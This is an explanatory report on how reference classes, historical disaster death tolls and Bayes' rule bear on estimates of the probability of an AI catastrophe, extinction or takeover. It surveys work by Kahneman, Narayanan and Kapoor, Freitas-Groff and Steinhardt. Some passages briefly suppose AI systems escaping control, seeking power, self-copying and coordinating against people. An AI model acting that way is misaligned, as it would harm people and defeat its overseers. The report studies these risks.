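# How outside-view evidence should constrain estimates of AI catastrophe probability

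## Outside views and how they bear on a probability

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for the chance that artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe. Published estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Most rest on arguments about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own, whether their makers can choose those goals, and whether anyone could still stop such a system once it was running. An estimate based on the particulars of the case in this way is an inside view. An outside view starts instead from how similar cases turned out, or from what other people believe.

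The arguments about AI are long, many of their premises concern systems more capable than any that exist, and able people who know the arguments well still disagree widely. An outside view is attractive because it draws on facts that don't depend on who is right, such as the death toll of past pandemics. It takes some work to determine what such facts imply about AI, if anything.

### The planning fallacy

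The distinction between inside and outside views comes from psychological research into why projects run late. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how cases of the same kind turned out, such as how well novels sell. They reported that people rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information. In planning, people therefore tend to underestimate time and cost, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. They recommended an "external approach" in place of the usual "internal" one. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) called these the outside view and the inside view, the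 names now in use.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes encountering the fallacy in his own work. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After the team had met weekly for about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had taken from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team's own book ended up taking eight years. Fox had known the figures for other teams but had not thought to use them in his own estimate a few minutes earlier, which was in line with everyone else's.

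Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. His general argument for the method is that a plan can fail in many ways, each of them improbable. If a plan faces ten independent hazards with a 10% chance each, the chance of avoiding them all is only 35%, but a planner who looks at them one by one sees ten things that will probably go fine. The record of past projects reflects the combined effect of such hazards, whether or not anyone can list them.

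Neglecting the record could make people too confident in either a story of AI catastrophe or a plan to prevent it. A detailed story in which AI kills everyone needs many steps to go one way, and a reader who finds it vivid may well overrate its probability. A plan for keeping powerful AI under control also needs many steps to go right.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters keep the inside view but move their intuitive estimate towards the average of the reference class, the set of similar past cases, and move it further when such intuitions are less reliable. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough index of accuracy is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. An editor who did no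 better than chance would score zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book of that type.

Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes from which to work out the index, and some people deny that AI has a reference class at all. Kahneman and Tversky described similar problems, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. They called these "essentially unique" and thought that a forecaster had only singular information to go on.

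Later evidence favours starting with the outside view where possible. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with US intelligence funding. It trained some of its volunteers in a short list of principles. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that using comparison classes was the only one of these principles associated with significantly better forecasts. Tetlock advises anchoring on the outside view and then adjusting with the inside view. However, the tournament's questions mostly looked less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so they differ from questions about a rare event that may be decades away.

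### How far to adjust

For probabilities, Bayes' rule governs the adjustment. A base rate is how often the outcome occurred in a reference class, per case or per year. A prior is the probability held before a given piece of evidence comes in. A base rate often serves as a prior, but Kahneman and Tversky distinguished a base rate, which is defined by the nature of the data, from a prior, which is defined only by coming before the evidence. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

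The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a count of past disasters gives a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, and someone who has also studied the arguments about AI believes the chance is 10%. The prior odds are 1 to 999 and the final odds are 1 to 9, so the odds have grown by a factor of 999 ÷ 9 = 111. Taken together, everything this person has learned beyond the base rate must therefore be about 111 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that is not.

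An outside view constrains an estimate only by setting how strong the further evidence must be. Any prior above zero can lead to a high probability if that evidence is strong enough. Raising a prior of 1% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, while raising a prior of 0.01% to 10% takes a ratio of 1,111. People who disagree about which past cases to count will therefore also disagree about how strong the arguments about AI need to be.

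A factor of 111 is large for a single argument to supply. Evidence can multiply the odds of catastrophe by that much only if it had at most a 1 in 111 chance of appearing in a world where AI causes no catastrophe. Suppose the evidence is that clever people have produced a persuasive case for catastrophe. If that had a one in ten chance of happening with no catastrophe on the way, it could multiply the odds by at most 10, which would raise a prior of 0.1% to about 1%. Several pieces of evidence can supply a larger factor together because their individual factors multiply, so seven that each double the odds would raise them by a factor of 128. The pieces must be independent, so seven restatements of one argument count only once.

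An outside view can supply either the prior or the Bayes factor. A rate of past disasters is a natural prior. An expert panel's opinion works better as a Bayes factor, whose size depends on how much more likely the panel would be to hold that opinion if it were true than if it were false.

### Which doom, and by when

All of this needs a definite hypothesis, but people use "doom" for at least four outcomes. From here on, an AI catastrophe means an event with AI as its proximate cause in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without mass death. An AI takeover differs from disempowerment in that AI systems must themselves seize control, and the loss of control need not be permanent.

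Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as distinct endpoints that may overlap, and add a third, the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They hold that extinction needs its own argument. Because people live across the planet in very different circumstances, that argument must show why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would fail, as well as describe an enormous disaster. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, as people hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back.

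The chance that AI disempowers humanity cannot be lower than the chance that AI drives it extinct, because extinction ends human control. The chance of an AI catastrophe is likewise at least the chance of a sudden extinction caused by AI, though an extinction drawn out over fifty years might miss the five-year limit. Catastrophe and takeover can each happen without the other. A small group of people could use AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion others without any takeover, and a takeover might kill nobody.

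Deadlines matter as much. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance per year that the event occurs given that it hasn't yet, is constant. Then a 10% chance within ten years implies about a 54% chance by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 implies only a 1.4% chance in the first ten years. Hardly anyone thinks the hazard from AI is constant, but the example shows how much two people who both say "10%" can disagree if they have different deadlines in mind.

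The best-known public numbers of the past two years vary on both counts.

| Who and when | Outcome | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
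| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10% to 20% |

Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and gave his figure at an event held by the news outlet Axios. Hubinger leads alignment science at the same company. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported Hubinger's estimate on 9 September, after a colleague had resigned and accused Anthropic of recklessness. One person could hold both estimates without contradiction, so Amodei is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger, even though his figure is more than twice as high. "Really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship propped up by AI, and without a deadline it also covers the next century.

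Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, was answering a BBC question about the ten-year claim. He immediately qualified his answer, saying, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate," as quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). But *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also said it would be silly to say only 1%, and that his estimate of the time before such a disaster has fallen from 30 to 50 years to perhaps ten or less.

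A month later Hinton gave the Guardian his range of 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already complained that the number had no basis in science or research. In 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a fair reason to quote a number, but it makes the number a poor input to Bayes' rule, because 5% or 30% might have conveyed the seriousness just as well.

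Nobody can grade these forecasts afterwards, either. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, but that waiting is little use when the event is human extinction. In surveys, many experts and skilled forecasters at least answer the same defined question, though their answers still differ widely.

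### What counts as an outside view

People use "outside view" to mean several different things. In 2019 Kokotajlo urged people who forecast AI to use the outside view far more than comes naturally, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he asked them to stop using the phrase. It had once meant forecasting from a reference class. He complained that people also used it for extending a trend, deferring to surveys or markets, shifting an estimate to correct a suspected bias, and distrusting AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. Some used it for priors that came from raw intuition. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of when transformative AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

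He worried that the studies supporting outside views, which tested reference classes, make other methods with the same name seem credible too. Someone who says "there is a bias towards short timelines, so on the outside view I'll lengthen mine" has chosen the size of the shift by intuition and has probably not looked for biases that run the other way.

One reader replied in the comments that most items on the list do belong together because they are forms of statistical reasoning, which works without a causal model of the subject. Deferring to experts assumes that experts are usually right in their own field, and extending a trend assumes that long-running trends seldom stop abruptly. Distrust of strange claims also fits. A person who knows no physics can dismiss a flyer about a secret quantum cure for cancer because nearly all such flyers are wrong. A later reviewer of the post drew a similar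 distinction between patterns and mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied to another critic that he had seen no good evidence that what the items have in common affects how far to trust them.

Wild claims on flyers are plentiful and almost always false. Warnings from leading researchers about the technology they build are a much smaller class, and their record is far less clear. The reader seems right that judgments about both are statistical, and Kokotajlo seems right that these judgments deserve very different amounts of trust.

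This report therefore keeps the term "outside view" and names the kind each time. It starts with reference classes: past disasters, feared technologies, and species and organisations that met more capable rivals. It then turns to two observations that might shift or correct a prior, human survival and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. The report also covers deference to experts, skilled forecasters, markets and AI forecasters, and what their track records are worth. It discusses distrust of strange claims only where someone has counted how earlier alarms turned out. Trends in AI capability are left out because they bear mainly on when powerful AI will arrive and much less on whether it will do harm.

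## Which past cases count as evidence about AI

Estimating a base rate requires a reference class, and every event belongs to many. Advanced AI is an invention, a commercial product, and one of many things that people have said could end the world. It may also be the arrival of something more capable than humans. Rates of disaster in these classes differ by factors of a thousand or more, and the records alone do not show which rate to use.

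### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a particular driver will have an accident this year. She is 22 and drives a large family car. Of the 10,000 drivers under 25 in the insurer's records, 800 had an accident last year, a rate of 8%. Of the 10,000 people who drive her model, 200 did, a rate of 2%. She belongs to both groups, so the insurer could estimate her risk at either 8% or 2%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

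The insurer could look only at young drivers of that model, but it has just eleven, one of whom had an accident. That is a rate of 9%, but one accident among eleven drivers wouldn't be very surprising if the true rate were 2% or 30%. The larger groups don't help, because their totals would be equally consistent with all eleven having had accidents or none. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His rule doesn't specify how much data is enough, or which class to use when several are equally narrow.

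Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief, and not only for the view that it is a frequency. Someone who thinks a probability is a degree of belief must still decide whether theirs should be 8% or 2%. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts ought to constrain it.

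An insurer with a million customers can check which way of grouping them predicts best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class in this way across many predictions, but cannot solve it for a single case, which is what anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe has.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all.

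1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement.
2. Induction needs a reference class, and extinction caused by AI has none.
3. Deduction needs a reliable model of the process, and nobody has one for AI.
4. Subjective judgement with neither basis is a guess, and no track record can show whose guesses to trust.
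5. Governments must be able to justify costly restrictions to the public, so these numbers should not guide policy.

The three-way division is reasonable, but a good estimate can mix the methods. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a sound estimate, the risk from asteroids, mixes them. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. The impact record therefore helps them estimate the risk of a global catastrophe even though it contains none, because a theory connects small impacts to large ones.

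Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no reference class, but they call this "a matter of degree, not kind". No forecast has a clearly correct class, and accuracy depends on how closely the process behind the past events resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses are at one end of their scale. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%. Politics is further along. Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction from AI far beyond that, and hold that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

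But if similarity comes in degrees, so does the strength of the evidence, and even a distant class gives weak evidence. A class can also be relevant to only one part of the question. Baum, in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, splits the risk into two factors: the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and the probability that the event leads to harm at least as bad as the collapse of civilisation. Past pandemics are evidence about how hard it is to kill a tenth of humanity, which matters for the second factor, but they are no guide to whether an AI system will escape control.

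Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about theory is stronger. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates rest on weaker assumptions than the asteroid model and do not address loss of control. A reader of the essay added that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, since the asteroid comes anyway, while AI risk exists only because people build AI. Companies also work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. There is therefore no natural "do nothing" case to measure the risk against, and any estimate is partly a forecast of what people will do about the danger.

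Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can use track records to detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

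That result depends on mixing the rare events in with all the others. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to each of a thousand independent events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. If 1% were right, about ten of them should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 23,000. At the true chance, most likely none would happen, so a record of rare-event forecasts could reveal the exaggeration. But it is hard to find a thousand rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, which is the reference class problem again.

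People make useful forecasts even without an obvious reference class. Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in a reply titled *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. The site's community put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows a group estimate moving toward the correct outcome as evidence came in, but it is one success, picked out afterwards, and wars have far more precedents than AI takeovers do.

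### From unreliable numbers to policy

The last step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a political principle as well as on probability. They hold that the burden of evidence lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. Other fields assign the burden differently. For example, a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

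They also make estimates themselves, though vaguer ones, with words such as "negligible." They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Hickman asks how much restriction would increase the risk, and what range of risks the policies are meant to cover.

Another reader replied with a thought experiment, tentatively credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose we learned from very reliable but unspecific information that aliens will reach Earth in twenty years. We would have no reference class and little theory to go on, but hardly anyone would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. The reader thought it would be worth spending 0.5% of US GDP to influence the aliens' values if there were a reasonable way to do so. The reader made this argument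 despite putting the existential risk from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use an example about aliens, but to make the opposite point. If two people announced an 80% chance of an alien landing within ten years, nobody should believe them without seeing their evidence. Both examples seem right. A probability stated without evidence deserves no weight, and good evidence that something powerful is coming deserves attention even if nobody can turn it into a probability. People still disagree about how good the evidence about AI is, and they can't settle that by pointing to the lack of a reference class.

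*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes further and argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 1% came from. A supporter of precaution could reply that Narayanan and Kapoor must show the chance is lower, and the two sides would then be arguing about who has the burden of proof.

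### Reference class tennis

Even people who accept weak evidence have to choose a reference class of past cases, and they can choose one that gives the answer they already want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his warnings of catastrophe, calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes such a dispute about AI that improves itself. One blogger had classed the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by his count, had come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared such AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and inferred that the next such change would bring a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude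 that people who expect things to carry on much as before will look far too conservative.

Whatever happens, someone in the debate will be able to say that AI was like the reference class they chose. Yudkowsky would rather drop the analogies and reason about causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

Yudkowsky accepts outside views in cases like homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished. The past cases in such studies are about as similar to the new case as they are to each other, and similar forces affect them all. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

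In an earlier mailing-list exchange with Hanson, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) set a stricter condition, that the data must be close to independent and identically distributed. He also said that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the result should be. Hanson answered that the article they were discussing did not require such data. In the comments on the 2010 essay, Hanson described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He said that outside views mostly use surface features already known to be useful, while inside views use longer chains of inference about underlying processes. He suggested looking at how well abstractions like "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served others who used them.

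The 2005 condition would rule out too much. The teams that Seymour Fox remembered when Kahneman asked him about textbooks were surely not identical to Kahneman's own. They were still useful precedents, because much the same things delay most groups that write a curriculum. Yudkowsky's later condition, that similar forces must be at work, allows for such precedents.

Experience from forecasting tournaments also counts against dismissing reference classes altogether. The reader who defended the term "outside view" against Kokotajlo pointed out that any political question has many possible classes, and that forecasters must choose among them partly by intuition. Even so, in the Good Judgment Project the use of comparison classes was associated with better accuracy. The reader allowed that this freedom of choice might do more damage elsewhere, and with AI it probably does, because tournament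 forecasters soon find out whether they were right and can learn which classes work. The plausible classes for a Greek exit probably also have rates much closer together than those for AI.

When asked how to choose a reference class, Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford, who he thought would probably recommend picking several classes and comparing their statistics (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting*, 2023). Kahneman said that if the statistics roughly agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking." The classes for AI give very different statistics, so forecasters have to think about which ones deserve weight.

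### Four tests for a reference class

The disputes above suggest four questions to ask of any proposed class:

1. Did the past outcomes come from a cause that would also operate with AI?
2. Could someone have drawn up the class without knowing how its members turned out?
3. Are there enough cases to support the rate?
4. Is the outcome counted the same as the outcome forecast?

Anyone who proposes a reference class should be able to name the cause its cases share, even if that cause varies in detail. For example, disasters have usually spared people in remote places because nothing was searching for them. That would also be true of an AI accident that spread without targeting anyone, but perhaps not of an AI system that was trying to kill everyone.

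The blogger's class of beliefs in a coming new world probably suffers from selection bias, because failed prophecies are easier to recognise as members than successful ones. Few people would think to include a prediction from 1800 that machines would transform human life, because it came true. The best protection is to write down the rule for membership before counting, and then to keep the cases that don't fit the pattern.

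Ruling out a lower rate of disaster takes more cases. If each case has an independent chance p of disaster, the chance that n cases all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit on p, which is about 3 ÷ n for large n. Four cases without a disaster rule out only rates above 53%. It takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 30,000 to reach 0.01%.

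The outcomes counted in past cases can differ from an AI catastrophe in severity or in the period they cover. A count of accidents gives at most the first of Baum's two factors, so estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires evidence about how often an accident grows into one. A rate per year also differs from a rate per invention, since an invention can stay dangerous for centuries.

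Hardly any class will pass all four tests for AI, partly because the tests conflict. Narrowing a class until its members share a cause with AI leaves few cases, just as the insurer ran out of young drivers. Some failures are worse than others. Having too few cases only makes the rate uncertain, while a rate from cases with no shared cause has little bearing on AI in either direction. A class chosen for its outcomes is worse, because it gives a biased rate that looks like data. A mismatch of outcomes can sometimes be fixed with evidence for converting one outcome into the other.

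### Freitas-Groff's exercise

The fullest attempt to find reference classes for AI catastrophe is *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can, and the paper is about AGI that surpasses them. Freitas-Groff chose six groups of events to which the arrival of such AI would plausibly belong, to give people a starting point that they could adjust in the light of other arguments.

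| Class | What he measured |
|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that go extinct; share of resources taken |
| Known threats of human extinction | Estimated chance of extinction |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources controlled |
| Historic inventions | Chance of extinction; chance of transforming the world |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people; share of the economy open to automation |
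| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect |

His two outcomes are human extinction and "takeover", meaning the share of humanity's available resources that AI ends up controlling. Neither matches the definition of AI catastrophe used here. Extinction leaves out a disaster that kills a billion people, and takeover in his sense could be good for humans. Where the data allowed, he made separate estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole lifetime of the technology.

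He then took a weighted average of the estimates. He started with equal weights, reduced the weight of any estimate that largely duplicated another, and sometimes adjusted for how convincing he found the comparison. Among the classes, he gave the most weight to species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. His pooled priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

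Freitas-Groff's estimate from consumer products depends heavily on how the rates are averaged. He included recalls of cars and meat, withdrawals of drugs, and the US standard for acceptable cancer risk. The resulting rates run from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%. Their weighted average is 2.29%, but their geometric mean, which gives very low rates much more influence, is 0.0645%, about 35 times lower. This class has plenty of cases, and there is little reason to suspect he chose it to make AI look dangerous. It still gives almost no information about extinction, because product recalls are not catastrophes and faulty products do not pursue goals. He acknowledges that such defects are probably quite different from AI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions.

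The definition of a class matters as much as the averaging. A single figure for extinctions among large animals comes out at 50% if humans count as a class of their own, about 6% if they count as one of eight great apes, and 0.1% if they count as one of 450 primates.

Some of his numbers also depend on an inside view. For species, he assumed that AI might do in ten years what took humans millennia, and he converted calendar time into "computational" time using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when advanced AI will arrive and how much computation it will have used. He weighted computational and calendar time equally. Anyone who rejects the forecast would have to redo those estimates.

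Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, admits to being "a bit fast and loose" with his models, and asks readers not to treat the priors as final. He answers the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread of rates helps show what range is reasonable. A list of classes also shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his results, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

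## Death tolls of past disasters and of AI accidents

Historians have rough death tolls for many of the wars, famines and epidemics that killed a noticeable share of humanity. Journalists and researchers now keep similar records of AI accidents, which have so far killed few people. Both records contain many small events and few or no enormous ones, so anyone estimating the rate of enormous ones has to extrapolate.

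### How the extrapolation works

A forecaster first estimates how often disasters above some modest size happen, and then how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. A common assumption is a power law:

rate of disasters at least k times the threshold size = rate above the threshold × k^(−α)

The exponent α sets how fast the rate falls as the death toll rises. Suppose floods that kill at least 100 people strike a country every two years on average. If α is 1, floods that kill at least 10,000 are 100 times rarer and strike every 200 years. If α is 2, they strike every 20,000 years. In either case, a century of records could easily contain no such flood. If the rate is constant, the chance of at least one disaster over a period is 1 − e^(−rate × years).

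The method works only if the same process produces both small and large disasters, as with asteroid impacts. The curve must also keep its shape beyond the data. A log-normal curve can look much like a power law across the disasters on record but fall far faster beyond them.

### Steinhardt's count

*Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft by the AI researcher Steinhardt, applied this method to the largest disasters in recorded history. He later published it as *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He wrote a program to collect events from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He also looked at technological disasters, but they had killed far fewer people. He left out genocides because the death tolls of the surrounding wars often already included the victims.

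The result was 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 killed at least 1% in under ten years: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. These are the five largest:

| Event | Years | Type | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | Epidemic | 27.2% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | Epidemic | 14.9% |
| An Lushan Rebellion | 755–763 | War | 4.6% |
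| Second World War | 1939–1945 | War | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | Epidemic | 2.2% |

Eleven of the 17 disasters have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt found that frequency fell roughly in proportion to severity (α ≈ 1), so disasters that kill 10% are ten times rarer than those that kill 1%, at about 0.2% a year. That is about 5% over 25 years, and about 14% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 (1 − e^(−0.002 × 74)).

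The 14% implied by Steinhardt's rate covers every cause in the record, and AI is not among them. Anyone who estimates a 14% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is therefore treating AI as about as dangerous as war, famine and disease combined. That is a large claim, though it could be correct.

The record also shows how hard it is to kill a tenth of humanity quickly. Only contagious disease has done it in under a decade, and the two epidemics that did so lasted longer than the five years allowed in this report's definition of AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe would have to be more than twice as deadly, relative to population, as any fast war or famine on the list.

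### How much depends on the curve

Both events above 10% happened before 1500, so the modern rate of 0.2% a year comes entirely from the fitted curve. That curve does not fit the modern events well. If α were 1, five or six of the eleven modern events should have killed at least 2% of humanity, and about one should have killed 10%. Only the Second World War and the Spanish flu passed 2%.

Fitting a power law to only the eleven modern events by maximum likelihood gives an α of about 2.7, which lowers the estimated chance of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity by 2100 from 14% to about 0.3%. Eleven events are too few to estimate α precisely. Values from about 1.3 to 4.5 are reasonably consistent with the data, and they imply chances from about 7% down to about 0.005%.

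Adding the older events flattens the curve, but probably too much. The list has six events from the seventeen centuries before 1500 and eleven from the five centuries since. Chroniclers were very unlikely to miss the Black Death, but a sixth-century famine that killed 1% of humanity may have left no usable death toll. If smaller disasters are missing from the early record, the largest ones make up too great a share of the list.

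One way around this problem is to count only the largest disasters, the plagues of 541 and 1346. Two in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, or a probability of roughly 7% by 2100. This seems easier to defend than the 14% estimate, because it doesn't require fitting a curve and doesn't depend on the missing smaller events. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and anything from about 1% to 23% by 2100 is consistent with them. The calculation also assumes that the world is still as vulnerable to plague as it was then.

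Steinhardt's curve fits smaller disasters poorly too. It predicts that events killing at least 0.1% of humanity happen every five years, but his data show only one about every twelve. He suggests that records of smaller disasters are incomplete, or that the true curve is log-normal. If it is log-normal, the very largest disasters are probably rarer than he estimates.

### Has the world become safer?

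The data contain many more disasters between 1850 and 1950 than in earlier periods, which Steinhardt suspects is due to better records. Two statistical tests found no sign that the rate changed between 1500 and 1900. Disasters became much less frequent from about 1950 or 1960. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, while the second half had one of each.

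A drop from 16 to three is unlikely to be luck, though wars and famines often occur together, so they are not independent. The evidence of a decline is weaker for the largest disasters. No disaster has killed 1% of humanity since 1945, but at a rate of 2% a year there would be a 20% chance of going 81 years without one. Steinhardt thinks that better food production may have reduced famine permanently. He attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he fears is ending.

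The longer trend depends on a few uncertain death tolls. A post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell found no clear trend in the risk of dying in a large atrocity from the thirteenth century to the twentieth. The thirteenth-century toll comes almost entirely from estimates of the deaths caused by Genghis Khan, and the seventeenth-century toll mostly from estimates for the fall of the Ming dynasty. Neither event is among Steinhardt's 17 fast events, because both took longer than ten years.

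Steinhardt also considered measuring time by economic growth instead of years. World GDP has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous 1,900 years, so if disasters kept pace with growth, they should be much more frequent now than they used to be. He saw no sign of this in the data. If he is right, faster growth driven by AI would not by itself be a reason to expect more disasters.

### Steinhardt's step from past disasters to AI

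Steinhardt acknowledges that technology as such has a good record. People have introduced many technologies, and in his data none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. He concludes that the mere novelty of AI cannot raise its risk far above the base rate. Instead, he looks for traits that AI might share with the things that did cause catastrophes, and sorts those into three groups:

- natural events that are very large from the start, such as changes in climate
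- new and well-adapted organisms that copy themselves, such as the plague bacterium
- coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power

He argues that a cause of global harm must either begin at a global scale or have some way of reaching it, such as copying or coordination. In his view AI has both of these, because software can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and AI systems could learn to coordinate in far larger groups than people can. AI systems may also seek power, and they could cause political unrest if they displaced enough workers. He draws similar lessons from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

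He also thinks that the safe record of other technologies should lower the estimate for AI, and that AI might reduce famine and unrest by speeding up research and making people richer. He gives these reasons for optimism less weight because many technologies share them, while hardly any can both copy themselves and coordinate in groups. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He did not calculate this increase from the historical record, and left its justification to a later essay.

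Part of this argument is still an outside view, because anyone can check that epidemics and wars account for nine of the 17 fast events, whatever they believe about AI. But Steinhardt picked out the traits after seeing which events were catastrophes. His count shows how often catastrophes involved self-replicators or coordinated groups, but forecasting requires knowing how often such things cause catastrophes, and nearly all pathogens and organisations never do. He makes a similar point about extinction, noting that a new pathogen does not usually wipe out its host, because it runs out of victims to infect.

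The traits could supply a Bayes factor, the ratio of their frequency among things that caused catastrophes to their frequency among things that did not. For example, if half of the causes of catastrophe were self-replicators but only one in twenty comparable harmless things were, self-replication would multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten. Nobody has counted how common the traits are among harmless things, and it is hard to say which harmless things would be comparable.

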